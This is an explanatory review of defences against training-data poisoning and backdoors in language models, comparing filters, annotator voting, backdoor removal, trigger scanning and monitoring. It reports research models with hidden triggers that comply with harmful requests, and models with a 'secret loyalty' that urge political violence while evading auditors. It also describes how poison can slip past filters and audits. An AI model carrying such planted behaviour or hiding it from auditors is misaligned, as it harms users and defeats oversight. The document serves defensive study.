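A developer that records the source of every document can remove a whole source once it turns out to be malicious, and can trace planted behaviour to whoever supplied the data. A record that nobody can alter also makes it harder for an employee to secretly add poisoned data. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, recommends tracking all training data this way. The developer could filter the data before training, or keep it and use it to guide tests of the finished model.

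Records help only when the developer has reason to suspect a source, and Reese and colleagues call it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and models it uses. A limit on how much text any one website can contribute works even when the developer suspects no one. A limit of 1,000 pages, for example, would have removed 97.5% of the 40,000 pages that Common Crawl held from the English-language Pravda site. It would also force an attacker who needed half a million documents, as Hu and colleagues did for their agent backdoor, to spread them over at least 500 sites. It would do little against someone who needs only 250 documents, or who leaves comments on thousands of other people's pages. The developer would also have to exempt large honest sites such as Wikipedia, which would then become more attractive targets.

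### Filters

Filters detect text that looks abnormal, so they are good at removing random characters and chat-format markers from web pages. They would probably miss a fluent article about a fictitious laboratory, because it looks like any other article.

Even in a small dataset, poison can be hard to spot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset and tried four filters. Three were anomaly detectors, which flag the text that differs most from the rest, and the fourth was a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poison at all. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where

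F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. The researchers set the filters to flag 2% of the data, roughly as many examples as they had poisoned, so precision and recall should be about equal. The best filter therefore probably caught fewer than 40 of the 100 poisoned examples and flagged about 60 harmless ones.

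A language model does better when the poison is openly alarming. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger planted conversations that urged users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random training conversations from each dataset were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was. One such find would be enough to start an investigation. But at 3.125%, a random sample of 100 contains about three poisoned conversations. At the poisoning rates that Souly and colleagues used in pre-training, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain none, so the monitoring model would have to read the whole corpus.

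Some poisoned data may show no visible sign of tampering. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested defenders who knew only that an attack was possible and others who knew exactly how it worked and what it aimed at. One defence had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer in the training data. The paper concludes that poisoning can survive defences of this kind. Inspecting the data more carefully may therefore not help a company that buys fine-tuning data from a supplier it does not trust.

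### Checks on annotators

Preference data needs different checks, since a swapped label can be attached to two ordinary-looking answers. The simplest is to have several people rate the same pair. Suppose 5% of annotators are dishonest, matching the share of bad labels at which Rando and Tramèr's jailbreak worked, and the company gives each pair to three randomly chosen annotators and follows the majority. The chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is

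3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007.

Having three people vote on each pair cuts the share that the attackers can swap from 5% to about 0.7%, well below the level that produced a working assistant backdoor. Honest people also disagree about answers, so being outvoted once doesn't show that someone is an attacker, but a person who is repeatedly outvoted on requests containing the same odd word is worth investigating. The main drawback is that labelling costs three times as much.

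The company can also train the assistant on requests that the annotators did not write, which keeps a trigger out of reinforcement learning. It can limit how much each account counts when it collects feedback from ordinary users. Neither measure would have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the ratings were presumably sincere, and neither protects pre-training.

### Training a backdoor away

Continued training on clean data weakens some backdoors and leaves others almost intact. Li and colleagues compared it with five other defences on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. They planted two behaviours, each with five kinds of trigger, and measured how often the behaviour still appeared:

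| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Further training on clean data | 38% | 84% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 82% | 83% |
| Removing some of the weights | 27% | 86% |
| Changing how the model picks words | 18% | 84% |
| CROW, which trains for internal consistency | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words | 0.1% | 42% |

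The 96% is probably a mistake, because all five results behind it are identical to those Li and colleagues report for a different task, making the model misjudge a text's sentiment. Their own jailbreak tests on this model averaged 84% with the trigger, and five of the six defences barely changed that figure. The sixth, CleanGen, lowered it to 42%, not far above the 33% of harmful requests that these poisoned models granted without a trigger. But CleanGen needs a second, unpoisoned model with the same vocabulary to check each word against, and a defender may not have one.

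Another method removes an unknown backdoor by first planting known ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, trained two triggers of their own into models that already had a hidden backdoor. The models' internal representations of the new and old triggers became more similar, and the old trigger began to set off the new response. They then trained the models to answer normally when the new triggers were present, which largely removed the hidden backdoor too.

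On a film-review task with three models of seven to eight billion parameters, the hidden backdoors worked 95% to 99% of the time before treatment and 3% to 6% afterwards. After ordinary training on clean data, the average success rate was still 41% in one model and about 90% in the other two. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also proposes planting a backdoor to remove unknown ones. The method needs the model's weights and some clean data, and works without knowledge of the attacker's trigger. But in the example Lin and colleagues analyse most closely, the hidden trigger only added a word to the start of the answer. They had no reason to test belief manipulation, because it has no trigger to overwrite.

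Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives slightly more reason for hope, citing a specialised training method that removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training and did not require knowledge of the trigger.

### Planting harmless backdoors as a test

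A developer could test whether its own training removes backdoors by planting one on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. It would choose a harmless behaviour that is easy to recognise, add a different number of poisoned examples for each of several triggers, and train the model as usual. It would then test every trigger after pre-training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The results would show how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs to survive each stage, in models larger than outside researchers can afford to test.

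The developers of Gaperon, a family of open English and French models, planted triggers that make an English text continue in another language. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), these triggers worked up to 99% of the time, although some early tests did not trigger the switch reliably, possibly because the developers had planted very few examples. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that its researchers preferred a harmless behaviour because training a model to write insecure code or abuse after a trigger can also make it behave worse without the trigger.

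A language switch alone would be a poor test for other threats, because safety training directly opposes a jailbreak but not a switch into French. A developer would learn more by also planting a preference for an invented printer and, for an agent, a harmless extra command. The developer could also use the planted triggers to check scanners, since it would know what they should find. It should keep the triggers secret or remove the behaviours before release, so that customers do not encounter them by accident.

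### Searching a finished model

People who download a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so they have to look for backdoors in the model itself. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find hidden jailbreaks in five versions of Llama 2. To make the backdoors strong, the organisers poisoned 25% of the preference data for each version, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr had needed. Triggers could be up to 15 tokens long, and with 32,000 possible tokens for each position, there were nearly 4 × 10^67 possible triggers of the maximum length.

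Twelve teams each submitted one trigger for each of five models. A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones, and the organisers added up the models' average scores. The total was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team's triggers scored −33.4 and the third team's −20.4. Four teams did about as well as random strings or worse. The runner-up recovered one planted trigger exactly and all but the last character of another.

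The contest was much easier than the real task. Contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organisers gave hints about the triggers. The two best teams also compared the five models. Because all five came from the same original model, a token whose internal representation had changed unusually in one model was likely to belong to that model's trigger. For four of the models, this cut the winning team's search from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender would rarely have such related models.

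The US research programme TrojAI, which began in 2020, tried two approaches. In weight analysis, the defender checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that this is quick and works best on small models when the defender has clean ones for comparison, but that the signs become too faint in large models. In trigger inversion, the defender works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. This takes much more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful method. Reese and colleagues conclude, however, that the number of possible inputs to large language models and the use of abstract triggers make traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models.

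That verdict looks too pessimistic for simple backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses what the model has memorised to narrow the search for triggers. When prompted with the special markers of its chat format, a backdoored model often reproduces fragments of the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner tests strings from these fragments, looking for ones that dominate the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its output far less random. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

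According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from answer to answer. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner needs access to a model's weights and should be one defence among several.

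False alarms are a serious problem for anyone checking thousands of downloads. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labels some clean models "suspicious" because they also contain oddities, and an early version reacted to a harmless programming tutorial. A search can also find a real weakness that no attacker planted, because models develop exploitable shortcuts by themselves, as Reese and colleagues found. In the contest, one of the winning team's strings worked better than the trigger the organisers had planted, although the two shared no tokens.

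A method can also come close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that insults the user only when a prompt begins with one exact string, which refers to deployment. The method ranked other phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would still know from these phrases to look for a trigger related to deployment.

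All these searches fail against belief manipulation because there is no trigger to reconstruct, so the defender has to test for the harm itself. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes the same point about coding models that write insecure code for everybody. Defenders can test for known kinds of security flaw, but testing for every opinion a propagandist might want to plant would be much harder.

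### Watching what the model does

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still catch it in use. Wang and colleagues developed a detector that looks for long runs of words that the model was almost certain to write. They report that it caught nearly every planted sentence in most tests, with few false alarms.

But they poisoned 10% of the training examples and gave them all the same target sentence. In their illustration, with 10,000 examples and three passes through the data, the model would train on that sentence 3,000 times. This repetition causes the abnormal certainty, so a backdoor planted with fewer or more varied examples might not show it. There is also no fixed sentence to detect when a model gives slanted answers about a politician.

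Someone with the weights can also monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that used a model's activations to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But researchers had built those sleeper agents as test models, and the signal is not always where a defender expects it. In the Gaperon model, language classifiers still labelled the text as English through most of the network, even though the trigger had already started the switch to French.

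Separate software that blocks dangerous answers helps against a jailbreak backdoor even if nobody finds the trigger. Limiting the files, tools and internet addresses an agent can access helps in the same way. Pallakonda and colleagues also inspect each tool call before it runs, which requires no access to the model's weights or training data.

The table rates each defence against each threat. Many of the ratings are judgements, because researchers have tested few of these combinations directly.

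| Defence | Gibberish after a trigger | Slant or false claim | Hidden jailbreak | Hijacked agent | Failure at chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source records and limits | Weak, because few documents are enough | Partial, best against large networks | Partial, helps trace annotators | Partial, best if the attack needs many documents | Partial |
| Filters | Good | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak against fluent errors |
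| Checks on annotators | Little use | Partial | Good for poisoned ratings | Partial | Partial |
| Clean training | Mixed | Weak | Good for web poison, weak for later poison | Mixed | Mixed |
| Trigger search | Good if the weights are available | Useless without a trigger | Partial | Good for fixed commands | Partial |
| Watching outputs | Good | Weak | Good with a separate safety filter | Partial | Weak unless someone checks the work |
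| Limits on agents | None | None | Little | Good, but not against approved channels | Little |

### A model with a secret loyalty

The hardest case Forethought considers is an advanced model that secretly serves one person, company or government. The model might pursue this aim all the time, judging for itself when to act, or only after receiving a password. A simpler attack would plant a password that switches off the model's safety training, so that the model obeys anyone who knows the password.

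Such a model could do the most damage inside an AI company. If it did much of the company's research, it could tamper with its successor's training and pass on the loyalty. Forethought thinks these attacks could become catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research. It recommends starting work on defences before then, so that defenders have time to improve their methods and companies can build the necessary security. Forethought describes its note as rough, and nobody has tested the scenario from end to end.

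Forethought wants researchers to stage contests between an attacking team that poisons a model and a defending team that tries to find or remove the poison. When one side wins, its method stays fixed while the other side improves. Forethought would put about 40% of additional effort into cases where the company tracks all its training data, tests the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. About 55% would go to cases where the company does everything except track the data, the situation Forethought expects if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Only 5% would go to cases where an attacker can also swap the model, because that is a computer security problem that better machine-learning methods can't solve. Forethought suspects that leading companies are now in this last position.

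One proposed experiment is to plant ten passwords, train them all out and see whether the attacker's unknown password disappears too. Lin and colleagues did something similar with two triggers, which is some evidence that it could work on simple backdoors. Another proposed experiment is to train in a "master password" that overrides all the others and add it to every conversation. Forethought also asks whether examining a model's internals can reveal a loyalty before anyone uses the password.

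Lamerton and Roger have since built a limited version of such a model. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence or sabotage, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of the intended situations and in at most 1% of situations involving a different politician. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing the politician's name failed to detect the behaviour with any of five methods, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the name, the best method succeeded 17% of the time.

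Forethought had guessed in January that such questioning could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. The experiment suggests this was too optimistic for a narrow loyalty, though auditors would have more chances to notice a model that pursued its aim all the time. Auditors could try every suspect in turn, but testing 500 politicians under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would require 500,000 conversations. They would also need clean models for comparison, because some models that had not been trained to be loyal also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts.

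The complexity of the behaviour also helps the defender. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed answer worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations. An attacker who must plant that much alarming text gives a data monitor many chances to find it. *Phantom Transfer* is worrying because it suggests an attacker might be able to train in a behaviour without any openly alarming text.

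### Poison has to be published first

An attacker who poisons the web has to publish the text before the developer trains on it. The developer can choose its filters afterwards, keep them secret and spend far more on computing than the attacker. Because Common Crawl is public, outsiders can search it too, and nobody can remove a page from copies that other people have saved. If someone finds one poisoned document, the developer can look for similar ones and drop them from the next training run.

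The size of the corpus reduces this advantage, but less than it may seem. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poison while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everything else. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million harmless ones. Staff couldn't read through that many to find the attacker, but the developer can discard them all. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to make models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

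However, the filter has to detect the poison. A filter that caught only 40%, slightly better than the best result on the mathematics dataset, would leave 150 poisoned documents, and the experiments do not show whether that is enough for a working backdoor. The filter might catch hardly any fluent propaganda.

Insiders and suppliers can poison private post-training data without publishing anything. Outsiders cannot inspect this data, and the attackers may know which checks the company uses. But these datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, so the company can read all of the data and record who supplied each example. It can also have different people collect the data and test the model, so that no single employee controls both.
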